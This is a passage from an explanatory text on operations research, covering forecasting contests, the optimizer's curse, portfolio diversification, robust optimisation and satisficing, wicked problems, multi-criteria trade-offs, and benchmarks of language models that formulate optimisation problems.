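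Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe a contest much closer to the daily work of OR. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, together with prices, promotions and special events. Contestants forecast the next 28 days of sales for single products, departments, stores, states and the company as a whole. The benchmark was exponential smoothing, an old method that averages past sales, giving the most weight to the latest. The winner's error was 22.4 per cent lower than the benchmark's, and the next four teams also beat the benchmark by more than 20 per cent.

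The contest favoured detailed models. A single product in a single store may sell nothing on most days, so a model can learn little from that product's records alone. But many contestants trained one model on thousands of products, so it could learn the effects of a holiday or a price cut from all of them. This gave flexible methods enough data to keep their variance down. Developers have since extended the idea to general forecasting models trained on series from many different fields.

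However, only 415 of the 5,507 teams in the fifth competition, or 7.5 per cent, beat the benchmark. Most did more than 13 per cent worse than exponential smoothing, and more than half failed to beat the rule that tomorrow's sales will equal the latest observed figure. The table of competitions therefore exaggerates the change, because it compares groups of methods in the first three contests and only the best entry in the last two. Some teams in the fifth may not have tried very hard, and the organisers do not know what methods most of them used. But 672 teams had at some stage produced a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark, and 257 of these did not recognise that it was better and chose a worse one as their final entry.

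The gains also depended on what the contestants were forecasting. Among the top 50 teams, the average improvement was 40 per cent for the company's total sales but only 3 per cent for single products. Random variation explains much of this difference. In the example of Friday sales, 40 weeks of records cut the error in the estimated level by more than half, but the error in the forecast for an actual Friday falls only from about 32 to 30, because sales still vary randomly from one Friday to the next. When 100 such products are added together, most of the random variation cancels out, and the same 40 weeks of records cut the error in the forecast of their total from about 1,040 to 300.

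### When detail pays

In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) doubts that the winners' accuracy would help a shop much. Suppose a store with none in stock will sell three of an item this week. A forecast of four is better than a forecast of six, but if the item comes in packs of eight, the manager orders one pack either way. Kolassa, who works for the software company SAP, looked at 929 products at a European retailer and found that only 18 per cent could be ordered singly. The most common pack size was 12. Makridakis and colleagues had argued that small gains in accuracy bring considerable savings in stock, but Kolassa points out that the studies they relied on covered cases such as aircraft parts and a drug company's monthly sales.

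Data can therefore be accurate and still make no difference to the decision. This store's managers might gain more by asking the supplier for smaller packs. Better data are worth having when a forecast does change the order, as in a large promotion. Kolassa expects complex methods to do best at retailers that rely on promotions, which Walmart mostly does not. But marketing departments keep inventing new kinds of promotion, so there may be few past examples of the next one.

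Detail is worth adding to a model when there are enough data to estimate it, the pattern lasts long enough to be useful, and the result could change what somebody does. An airport that handles the same flights every week can meet all three conditions, so its managers have good reason to estimate the baggage handlers' work in ten-minute periods. For a mine that will open in fifteen years, decades of accurate records may describe a market that no longer exists. With a more detailed model of Milwaukee's playgrounds, the officials would only have had to guess more numbers.

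## Whether the best answer in the model is good in the world

Even a model with the right amount of detail will contain some wrong numbers. How much a wrong number matters depends on where it appears in the model, as small changes to the workshop's figures show.

The owner estimated the profit on each item of the second product at 40. Making 50 of each product remains the best plan as long as the true figure is between 25 and 50. Above 50, she would earn more by replacing items of the first product, which earn 50 each, with items of the second. Below 25, she would earn more by making two fewer of the second, which would free enough material for one more of the first. If the true figure is 52, the best plan is to make 100 of the second product and none of the first, for a profit of 5,200, but the old plan would earn only 100 less.

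An error in the constraints can do more harm. If the first product really needs 2.2 units of material instead of 2, the plan of 50 and 50 needs 160 units, but the workshop has only 150. If it starts with the second product, it can still make 45 of the first and earn 4,250. If it starts with the first product, it can make only 40 of the second and earns 4,100. If it has promised a customer 50 of each, it breaks the promise. The foreman's plan of 40 and 50 earns 4,000 and stays feasible as long as the first product needs no more than 2.5 units.

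The foreman's plan is safer because it leaves 20 units of material unused, though he did not set out to protect the workshop against bad data. A solver removes such slack when it can turn the material into profit. Suppose an optimal plan uses up ten resources completely, and each estimate of use is as likely to be too low as too high, independently of the others. The chance that none of the ten runs short is then (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

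Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. They changed the uncertain figures slightly and checked whether each program's original optimal plan still met the constraints. When the figures changed by only 0.01 per cent, 13 of the 90 plans could break at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent.

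Such a tiny change can matter when a constraint depends on a small difference between large numbers. If a plant takes in 10,000 tonnes, sends out 9,999 and must keep one tonne in reserve, an error of 0.01 per cent in the intake removes the whole reserve. But most of the 90 plans did not fail this badly, so not every optimum is fragile, and each model needs to be tested.

### The optimizer's curse

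Choosing the option with the highest estimate also makes disappointment likely, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose two options are both worth zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, both estimates are too low a quarter of the time. The higher estimate is then −1, and otherwise it is +1, so it averages +0.5 even though both options are worth zero.

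James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their main example, in which the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, the chance that all n do is F(v)ⁿ. The highest estimate therefore has the density nF(v)ⁿ⁻¹f(v), where f is the density of a single estimate. With three options, the highest estimate averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85.

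| Options, all worth zero | Average of the highest estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

A short proof covers options of unequal value. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, while the true value of c is no higher than that of b. So the overestimate of c is at least as large as the overestimate of b. The overestimate of b averages zero, because b is the same option whatever the estimates are. The overestimate of c therefore averages zero or more.

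The effect shrinks as the options move further apart, because the errors then change the choice less often. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation, which raised the average disappointment for three options worth −1, 0 and 1 from 0.22 to 0.54. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If two estimates are always too high or too low together, as when both rest on the same guess about the size of an oil field, choosing the higher one adds no bias.

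A satisficer can be disappointed too, because anyone who selects on a noisy estimate tends to choose an option whose estimate is too high. Suppose every option is worth zero and the owner accepts the first one with an estimate above 0.85. The accepted estimate will be about 1.4 on average, so she will be more disappointed than someone who picks the best of three.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options, using the same weighting that a planner can apply to an unreliable district survey. If true values vary around a known average with standard deviation s, and estimates have errors with standard deviation e, the estimate gets a weight of s²/(s² + e²) and the average gets the rest. With an average of 0 and s = e = 1, the weight is one half. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of three averages 1.20, but the true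 value of that option averages 0.60. Halving every estimate removes this expected disappointment, because the highest estimate then also averages 0.60.

Shrinking the estimates changes what the owner should expect, but it can change what she should choose only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose new products typically earn 400 a week, with a standard deviation of 100.

| New product | Estimate | Error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected estimate |
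| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, from the salesman's guess | 600 | 200 | 0.2 | 440 |
| B, from a month's trial | 520 | 50 | 0.8 | 496 |

Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker may not know where to get these probabilities. One source is the spread of the options, which hierarchical statistical methods use to estimate the average and the weight together. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describes an article that independently reached similar results a year after Smith and Winkler. Other researchers cited that article three times in twenty years.

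The curse also affects research on optimisation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identifies 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from data-driven decisions. In all but two, the researchers calculated the gain from a model's predictions of what would have happened under other decisions. If the same errors affect both the choice of a decision and the estimate of its gain, the estimate is too high.

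Bastani and colleagues tested this on the problem of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built artificial data, closely matched to a real programme, in which no assignment could do better than chance. The usual method still gave an estimated gain in employment of about 60 per cent. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

Many researchers try to prevent this by splitting their data, choosing a policy with one half and evaluating it with a model built from the other. This removes errors due to chance, but it does not remove a bias that both models share, such as treating a curve as a straight line. If officials originally assigned people at random, researchers can use a safer check that needs no model. They can look at results for the refugees whom officials happened to send where the new policy would have sent them. After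 Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the criticised teams developed estimates of this kind, which did establish gains. The policy may therefore have been good even though the original evidence for it was flawed.

### Portfolios and the 1/N rule

Investment is a hard test of optimisation because small differences in the forecasts can produce very different portfolios. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to combine assets to get the best balance of expected return and risk. The calculation needs an expected return for each asset and a measure of how the assets move together. Analysts usually estimate both from past returns.

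DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example. Two assets both have a true return of 8 per cent and a volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If an analyst instead estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the weights are proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91, because the volatilities are equal. Dividing both by their sum of 0.17 gives 635 per cent in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first.

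The analyst expects this portfolio to return 14.4 per cent. Its true average return is 8 per cent, the same as the equal split's, but its volatility is 26 per cent instead of 20.

DeMiguel and colleagues compared fourteen optimising models with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets. They used seven sets of monthly returns and tested each model on later months that had not been used to fit it. No model consistently beat 1/N on return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor or the amount of trading required. They calculated that the basic Markowitz model would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat 1/N with 25 assets, whereas analysts commonly use five or ten years. The study was published in a journal in 2009 as *Optimal versus naive diversification*, with the same main findings.

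*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the fault lay in the forecasts, because estimating expected returns from short, recent samples often gives implausible figures. It found that with longer samples or other simple inputs, optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. A 2025 restatement defended the same view. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gained substantially from optimising.

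The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues also blamed errors in expected returns more than errors in the measures of risk. Of their fourteen models, the one with the best return for its risk ignored expected returns and minimised risk without allowing negative holdings, though its lead over 1/N was not statistically significant. They offered 1/N as a benchmark, not as a recommended strategy. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and reported that 1/N is still hard to beat. An investor whose only information about future returns is a few years of records therefore has little reason to optimise on those records, while one with real information would waste it by splitting the money equally.

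### Robust optimisation and its price

Shrinking an estimate improves it, but the optimal plan may still leave no room for error. Robust optimisation adds that room by giving each uncertain parameter a range and requiring the plan to meet every constraint for every combination of values within those ranges. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call the resulting model the robust counterpart of the original.

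Suppose the foreman believes each unit of the first product may need up to 2.5 units of material. The material constraint becomes 2.5x + y ≤ 150, and the best plan in whole units is 33 of the first product and 67 of the second, which earns 4,330. The foreman's own plan of 40 and 50 gives the same protection but earns 4,000. If the owner adds this risk to the model as a constraint, she can get the same protection by giving up 170 a week instead of 500.

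Guarding against the worst value of every parameter at once can be needlessly cautious, since errors seldom all go the same way. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way to choose the amount of caution. Let the normal need for material of product j be aⱼ, and let the true need differ from it by up to dⱼ. The analyst picks a number Γ, and the plan must survive any Γ of the parameters taking their worst values together:

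Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + (the largest total of dⱼxⱼ over any Γ products) ≤ 150

Suppose both products may need up to a quarter more material than expected, so that d is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

| Parameters allowed to go wrong (Γ) | Best plan | Profit | Price of the protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 4,500 | 0 |
| 1 | 33 and 67 | 4,330 | 170 |
| 2 | 20 and 80 | 4,200 | 300 |

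The approach is more useful in large models. If a constraint contains 100 uncertain parameters with independent errors that are equally likely in either direction, the chance of breaking it is at most e^(−Γ²/200). Protecting against 31 of them brings this below 1 per cent. The calculation fails if the errors have a common cause, such as a bad batch of timber that makes every product use more material.

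Surprisingly, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that the robust plans for the NETLIB problems lost almost nothing compared with the optimum. The loss is this small when many plans are nearly as good as the best one and some of them are much less fragile. It grows with wider ranges for the uncertain data, and the NETLIB tests used narrow ones.

Preparing only for the single worst outcome can still be a poor use of effort. *De-risking solutions to optimization problems* (2026) compares several plans for running a 30,000-node power network by the thermal risk on each line. The plans designed to limit this risk were all much less risky than the ordinary optimal plan. But the one that concentrated on the worst line was the least attractive of them, and those that reduced the average risk over the worst five or ten lines did better.

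Experienced people may also be able to dismiss the worst case. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) proves that, when the robust plan is very different from the most optimistic one, the robust plan's worst outcomes are those in which some other plan would have done extremely well. A manager with good reason to believe that no plan can do that well can rule out those outcomes and need not protect against them.

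### Robust satisficing

Managers often find it easier to name an acceptable profit than to say how wrong their data might be. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2025) cites a survey of 74 executives studying for business degrees. Over 90 per cent said their companies set a profit target in every accounting period.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from such a target, which resembles Simon's aspiration level, and look for the plan that holds up best as reality departs from the data. The Sim of this method is the same Melvyn Sim who had worked with Bertsimas on the price of robustness. For a target τ, the method finds the plan x with the smallest number κ such that, for every possible distribution P of the uncertain quantities:

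τ − (average profit of x under P) ≤ κ × (distance from P to the past data)

The distance is the smallest average change to the past records that would turn them into P. If demand in every week were 10 units lower than in the records, the distance would be 10. The number κ, called fragility, limits how far profit can fall below the target for each unit of distance. Unlike robust optimisation, the method sets no boundary beyond which the plan is unprotected.

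Suppose the workshop can choose between a specialised plan and a flexible one. The specialised plan earns 4,500 if demand matches the forecast, and 60 less for each percentage point by which demand falls short. The flexible plan earns 4,300 if demand matches the forecast, and 30 less for each point of shortfall.

| Shortfall in demand | Specialised plan | Flexible plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 4,500 | 4,300 |
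| 5 points | 4,200 | 4,150 |
| 10 points | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| 20 points | 3,300 | 3,700 |

With robust optimisation, the owner must say how large a shortfall to guard against. She would choose the specialised plan for a shortfall below 6.7 points and the flexible plan for a larger one. With robust satisficing, she sets a target of, say, 4,200. If shortfalls of up to 100 points are possible, the specialised plan has a fragility of 57 and the flexible plan 29, so she chooses the flexible plan. A target above 4,300 would rule out the flexible plan, which could not reach it even with a perfect forecast.

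The choice at 4,200 may surprise her, because if demand falls short by five points, the specialised plan still meets her target and the flexible plan misses it. The method minimises how fast profit can fall below the target, rather than maximising how far demand can fall short before profit misses it.

Ben-Haim's version of robust satisficing ranks plans by the largest error they can withstand while still meeting the requirement. For a target of 4,200, that is 300/60 = 5 points for the specialised plan and 100/30 = 3.3 for the flexible one, so he would choose the specialised plan. For a target of 4,000, the figures are 8.3 and 10, so he would choose the flexible one. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to searches in which each trial is expensive, looking for the setting that can withstand the largest disturbance and still be good enough. Its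 method did far better than the alternatives in tests on artificial and real problems.

An owner who would lose her workshop if she fell even slightly short on a fixed loan payment has reason to care how soon that happens. The size of the shortfall matters more if she can borrow to cover it.

Sim and various colleagues have compared the Long, Sim and Zhou method with its rivals. Long, Sim and Zhou tested it on investment portfolios and on a network of warehouses that hold and exchange stock. They found that it performed better on new data and so eased the optimizer's curse. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021) found that it generally beat robust optimisation when they tuned both methods on withheld parts of the data. In studies of wine investment and of pricing several products, Sim and colleagues combined it with forecasts. The combination earned more, at lower risk, than the usual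 practice of optimising as if the forecast were correct, and its advantage was greatest when data were scarce.

A newer comparison, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), is by researchers who did not devise the method. It studies what happens when conditions change after the data are collected. Suppose conditions change by 10 units, and each unit can add 60 to the loss. If the analyst prepared for a change of 10, robust optimisation removes this addition from the paper's upper limit on the loss. If the analyst prepared for only 4, the other 6 units can still add 360. Robust satisficing with a fragility of 30 limits the addition to 300, whatever size of change the analyst expected. Both methods give up some profit for this protection.

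Li and colleagues therefore favour robust optimisation when analysts know the size of a change but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when analysts know the direction but badly underestimate the size. Li and colleagues tested the second situation on an inventory problem in which planners know that demand will rise but may misjudge by how much. Robust satisficing had the lower total cost when early orders were cheap and planners greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and robust optimisation had the lower total cost once planners overestimated the rise.

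Li and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, for a broad class of convex problems, an analyst can match each target with a range so that the two methods give the same plan. Outside that class they can differ, and *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs satisficing solutions that are not robustly optimal for any size of range. Where the proof applies, the practical difference is whether people have to supply a target or the size of a range, and satisficers can use the same solvers as optimisers.

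Research is spreading to other decisions. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), for example, works out how a monopolist should set prices to reach a revenue target when it is unsure what customers will pay.

### Being right where it matters

Some optimisers question whether the whole model has to be accurate. Bonvin and Srinivasan, in *On the Use of Models for Dynamic Real-Time Optimization*, argue that it needs to be accurate only about the conditions that identify the optimum. They write about industrial processes, where engineers can take measurements and adjust the controls as they go.

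In one example, a car must travel 1,000 metres and stop in the shortest time, without exceeding 40 metres per second. The model assumes a flat road, while the real one has slopes of up to 5 per cent that nobody has measured. The best plan for the flat road is to accelerate as hard as possible to the speed limit, hold that speed, then brake as hard as possible. These three stages are still right for the real road, although the exact forces and times are wrong. So the driver can follow the speedometer and correct the braking point after each run.

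| Run | Stopping point (metres) | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,020 | 35.19 |
| 2 | 1,002 | 34.72 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 34.68 |

A driver with a perfect map of the slopes would also have taken 34.68 seconds.

The workshop's model has a similar core. Its solution uses up all the hours and all the material, and this remains best, apart from rounding to whole units, whenever the first product needs more than 1.5 units of material. If it needs 2.2, the owner will run out of material before the end of the first week. She can then shift production towards the second product until the hours and the material run out together, at about 41 of the first product and 59 of the second. That plan earns 4,410, which is 80 more than the robust plan of 33 and 67, without her having to measure the material precisely.

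This is Lindblom's correction by small steps, with a model used to choose the target. It works only if she can repeat the decision, see the result and recover from the first mistakes. The builder of a single bridge cannot do this, and so needs the margin in advance. Bonvin and Srinivasan warn that people who keep updating a model to fit new measurements may, if its form is wrong, end up with one that predicts the measurements well but still leads them away from the optimum.

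### Errors outside the range

Robust methods protect a plan against errors somebody has thought of. Suppose nobody has noticed that the workshop can sell only 60 of the second product a week. The ordinary plan of 50 and 50 is unaffected. The robust plan of 33 and 67 leaves seven items unsold, so its profit falls from 4,330 to 4,050, even before counting the cost of making them. The more cautious plan of 20 and 80 falls from 4,200 to 3,400. The more the workshop protected itself against a shortage of material, the more it made of the second product, whose market it had not examined.

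Optimising makes such faults more likely to matter because it often moves a plan away from familiar conditions. A University of Utah teaching note, *Role of a modelling error an optimization problem*, describes a straight line that fits a response well over its usual range. Maximising along the line leads far outside that range, to a response that does not exist. The note advises improving the model. It calls keeping the line and imposing an arbitrary cap a mistake, because the result may be far from the real optimum. Practitioners are often less strict about using limits. A limit like Brown and Rosenthal's on how far a new plan may move from the last one lets people check the plan against experience, but gives no information about conditions beyond the limit.

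Comparing a model with past events can reveal some structural faults. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Validation of Programming Models*, recommend first entering what people actually did and checking whether the model permits it, a simple test that analysts often neglect. If the workshop made 40 of each product last week and the model does not permit that plan, the model is wrong. They also describe a common fault in linear programs of farming. If each region has only one constraint, such as its land, the optimal plan has at most one crop per region, a pattern real farmers seldom choose.

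Such tests cannot certify a model. McCarl and Spreen call validation fundamentally subjective, because the modellers choose the tests, the data and the pass mark. The feasibility test also would not have revealed the limit of 60 sales, because last week's plan was well below it.

Someone must also choose the range or the target. If the foreman says that the first product may need up to 2.2 units of material, the robust plan earns 4,410. If he says 3, it earns 4,250. Records of past use would help settle the figure, but a foreman who is blamed for shortages but gets no credit for profit has a reason to name the higher number.

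Sim and colleagues suggest deriving the target from the data. They find the plan that seems, from the records, to have the highest average profit, and subtract χσ/√S from that average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the plan's profit, S is the number of records and χ sets how cautious the target is. With an average of 4,500, a standard deviation of 300 and 36 weeks of records, the target is 4,450 if χ is 1 and 4,400 if χ is 2. Everything in the formula except χ comes from the records. The owner, her bank and her staff might each choose a different χ, depending on what they would lose if the workshop missed its target.

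## Whether goals and trade-offs can be fixed in advance

More records would improve the workshop's forecasts, but they would not settle whose losses should matter most when the owner, her bank and her staff set a profit target. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that public policy constantly raises this difficulty. They held that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so nobody can sensibly call a social policy optimal "unless severe qualifications are imposed first".

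### Wicked problems

Rittel, a design theorist, and Webber, a city planner, called these problems wicked. They contrasted them with tame problems, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, where everyone can tell what the task is and when it is finished. Of the ten properties of wicked problems they listed, four matter most for choosing a method.

| Property | Explanation | Difficulty for planners |
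| --- | --- | --- |
| No definitive formulation | Street crime may come from too few police, too many guns or too few opportunities, and each explanation points to a different remedy | They cannot write down the whole problem before they consider solutions |
| No stopping rule | Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience | They cannot prove that the work is finished |
| No true or false answers | People judge a plan by their own interests and values | They have no neutral test of which plan is best |
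| No free trials | A city cannot build a motorway, see how it works and then easily correct it | They cannot safely learn by trial and error |

These properties also create problems for the alternatives to optimisation. A planner who stops because the money has run out may call her plan good enough, even though it may not meet any standard she set beforehand. Rittel and Webber also criticised incrementalism, because treating a symptom in small steps can make the larger problem harder to deal with. For example, a city that relieves congestion one junction at a time might encourage people to move to suburbs that buses cannot serve.

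Rittel and Webber wanted planning to be an argument in which participants gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution. Problem structuring methods try to organise such an argument. Vermaas argues in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* that better methods cannot resolve wicked problems, because these arise from present institutions, and that planners should treat public opposition as a chance to learn.

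### A difference of degree

Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, describes "wicked" and "tame" problems as the ends of a continuum, and notes that some researchers place moderately structured problems near the middle.

The ten properties also do not always occur together, so calling two problems wicked can hide differences in how to handle them. The people who want a bridge may all agree on what it is for, but a finished bridge is hard to correct, so its engineers need a safety margin. Parents, pupils and governors may disagree about school meals, but the school can experiment because it can change its caterer every year.

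Most disputed problems also contain parts that an analyst can solve. People in a city may argue for years about whether to build a motorway, but engineers can still calculate the cheapest line for each proposed route. Conversely, the workshop's model looks tame only because everyone agreed that the aim was to maximise the owner's weekly profit. The criticism of the labels is therefore sound, but Rittel and Webber's main point still holds, because even a moderate disagreement about goals leaves an optimisation model without an agreed objective.

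Dunn's own example shows how hard it is to say which formulation is right. Tenants of an office building complained about long waits for the lifts. Engineers proposed more lifts, faster lifts or a computerised control system, but the rents did not justify the cost. A young assistant suggested putting mirrors in the lift lobbies. The mirrors relieved people's boredom, and the wait seemed shorter. In Dunn's terms, the engineers had made a Type III error, which means formulating the wrong problem.

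Dunn calls the mirrors the correct formulation, but they were correct by the manager's standard, which was to stop the complaints. A courier who loses ten minutes on every delivery would still want a faster lift.

### Weights and undominated options

Analysts have developed several ways to help people whose goals conflict. Suppose a council must close a bridge for repairs and has four offers from contractors.

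| Plan | Cost (thousands of pounds) | Days closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap | 60 | 31 |
| Middle | 90 | 27 |
| Weak | 95 | 29 |
| Fast | 110 | 15 |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The middle plan dominates the weak one, so the council can drop the weak plan without deciding what a day of closure is worth. No plan dominates any of the other three, and choosing among them means trading money against time.

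Removing dominated plans helps less when there are many criteria. Suppose 100 plans have independent random scores for cost and delay. The tenth cheapest plan is undominated only if it has the shortest delay of the ten cheapest, and the chance of that is one in ten. Adding up the chances for all the plans gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5 undominated plans on average. With three criteria there would be about 14, and with five about 44.

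The council can narrow the choice further by putting a price on delay. If each day of closure counts as w thousand pounds, the totals are 60 + 31w for the cheap plan, 90 + 27w for the middle one and 110 + 15w for the fast one. The cheap plan is best if w is below 3.125, and the fast plan is best if w is above it. The middle plan is never best, because it beats the cheap one only when w is above 7.5 and the fast one only when w is below 1.67. Pricing delay therefore rules out the middle plan, even though neither of the others dominates it.

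The calculation also reduces what councillors need to agree on. One who values a day at 1,000 pounds and another who values it at 3,000 both want the cheap plan, so they can choose it without agreeing on the value of a day.

In multi-criteria decision analysis, people often score each option on every criterion and weight the criteria. Suppose the best plan on each criterion scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the others fall in between. With a weight of 40 per cent on cost and 60 per cent on delay, the fast plan scores 60 and the cheap plan 40. Then another contractor offers to do the work for 100,000 pounds in 47 days. Nobody would accept this offer, but it changes the ranking. The cheap plan's closure is now halfway between the shortest and the longest, so its delay score rises from 0 to 50 and its total to 70, which puts it ahead of the fast plan.

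This happens because the 60 per cent used to stand for a difference of 16 days and now stands for 32. Careful analysts avoid the mistake by asking about a specific change, such as how much the council would pay to shorten the closure from 31 days to 15, rather than whether delay matters more than cost in general.

Better questions do not help if people give different answers. Suppose the treasurer values a day at 1,000 pounds and the shopkeepers value it at 10,000. The average is 5,500 pounds, which favours the fast plan. If the analyst instead asked how many extra days each side would accept to save 1,000 pounds, the answers would be one day and a tenth of a day. Their average is 0.55 days, which values a day at about 1,800 pounds and favours the cheap plan. Each side's preferences are the same in both calculations, so the result depends on how somebody chooses to average them.

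Goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed in the 1950s, replaces prices with targets. With targets of 100,000 pounds and 30 days, the council would minimise:

a × (thousands of pounds over 100) + b × (days over 30)

The numbers a and b represent how serious each kind of overrun is. The cheap plan scores b and the fast plan 10a, while the middle and weak plans both score zero. The model therefore ranks the middle and weak plans equally, although one dominates the other. Analysts need a further step to look for improvements after a plan has met the targets.

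More ambitious targets avoid the tie but again put a price on each day. With targets of 50,000 pounds and 10 days, every plan misses both, and the formula ranks the plans exactly as if a day cost b/a thousand pounds. A variant minimises the largest miss instead of the total. If the targets are 80,000 pounds and 25 days, and missing by 20,000 pounds is as serious as missing by five days, the middle plan wins. This variant can therefore find plans that would not rank first at any price per day, but people still have to agree on the targets and on how to compare the misses.

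### Limits instead of weights

Rosenhead's alternative, satisficing on separate dimensions, requires only a limit from each party. Suppose the treasurer will accept a cost of up to 100,000 pounds and the shopkeepers a closure of up to 30 days. The weak plan passes, at 95,000 pounds and 29 days, but the cheap plan, at 60,000 pounds and 31 days, exceeds the shopkeepers' limit by one day.

Most people would probably prefer the cheap plan to the weak one, since it saves 35,000 pounds for two more days of closure. Someone would have to value avoiding a day of closure at more than 17,500 pounds to prefer the weak plan, and they would then like the fast plan even better. The limits also allow the weak plan although the middle one dominates it, just as the limits for the workshop allowed the second-hand saws.

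Defenders of limits can answer that the treasurer and the shopkeepers may accept each other's limits even if they never agree on what a day is worth. A limit may also describe the situation better than a price does. If the Christmas market opens on the bridge after 30 days, the thirty-first day is far worse than the thirtieth, which a constant price per day would not reflect. But if the shopkeepers picked 30 because it is a round number, their choice costs the council 30,000 pounds, the difference in price between the middle plan and the cheap one.

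Each party also has a reason to name a tighter limit than it needs. If the shopkeepers say 28 days, only the middle plan passes, and if they say 20, no plan does. Parties have a reason to exaggerate weights too, but a limit lets a single party veto a plan. Commuters who use the bridge but aren't represented at the meeting can't set a limit, so people still have to decide whose interests count.

An analyst can keep the advantages of limits and reduce their drawbacks by removing the dominated plans and then showing the effect of a small change in each limit. One more day of closure would save 30,000 pounds. Another 10,000 pounds in the budget would allow the fast plan and shorten the closure from 27 days to 15. The treasurer might offer the shopkeepers part of the 30,000 pounds in exchange for the extra day. The treasurer and shopkeepers would then choose between actual proposals, as Lindblom's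 officials did, without agreeing on a general price for delay.

### Turning a description into a model

All these methods need someone to write the goals, limits and options in mathematical form. Language models can now do much of this. They turn a description in ordinary words into variables, an objective and constraints, and write code for a solver. Many systems then run the code and use any error messages to fix it.

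The scores from 2025 need careful interpretation because many of the test questions were faulty. In *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), eleven experts found errors in 54 per cent of the problems in IndustryOR, a widely used test set. *OptiMind* (2025) corrected this set and two others. The same language model scored 40 to 60 per cent on the original versions and 70 to 90 per cent on the corrected ones.

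Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, gave eleven language models 561 fully stated problems that experts had reviewed. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 91 per cent and the worst 37 per cent. Across all the models, accuracy was 94 per cent on problems that split into independent parts, but 27 per cent on five problems designed for column generation, the method of adding variables as needed that Pilkington used for cutting glass. The test did not include the newest models, so the figures may understate what models can now do.

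*NLData2Opt* (2026) reports that generated models often refer to quantities they have not defined, or supply data for quantities that do not exist. These mistakes stop the program and the software reports them, so the language model can try again. Other mistakes produce no warning. In Li and colleagues' test, the solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 programs, but 338 of these gave the wrong answer because the model, though solved correctly, did not match the description.

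### Missing facts

Clients rarely describe their problem completely. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production planner who reports the factory's normal capacity but forgets the scheduled overtime. The optimal plan may then outsource work that the factory could have done itself.

In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice such gaps. They took 100 complete problems, removed some of the facts about objectives, rules or assumptions, and let the models question a simulated user who answered only what they asked. One missing fact was whether a courier must return to the starting point. The strongest of the four models, Opus 4.8, asked about every important missing fact in 58 per cent of runs. Models often assumed an answer without checking it.

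Ge and colleagues then had a model keep a list of unresolved gaps and offer the user a choice of answers. This raised one model's success rate from 51 to 68 per cent, but the model asked about ten questions per problem instead of two. The list helped less when the questions were open-ended, and the model stopped too early in about 40 per cent of those runs.

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to professional work. It gave eleven language models 31 tasks from paid projects in ten industries, with the clients' original documents and data stripped of identifying details. The models could question a simulated client at any stage. A hidden program checked whether the models' plans met every requirement and compared the results with solutions that experts had delivered and the clients had accepted.

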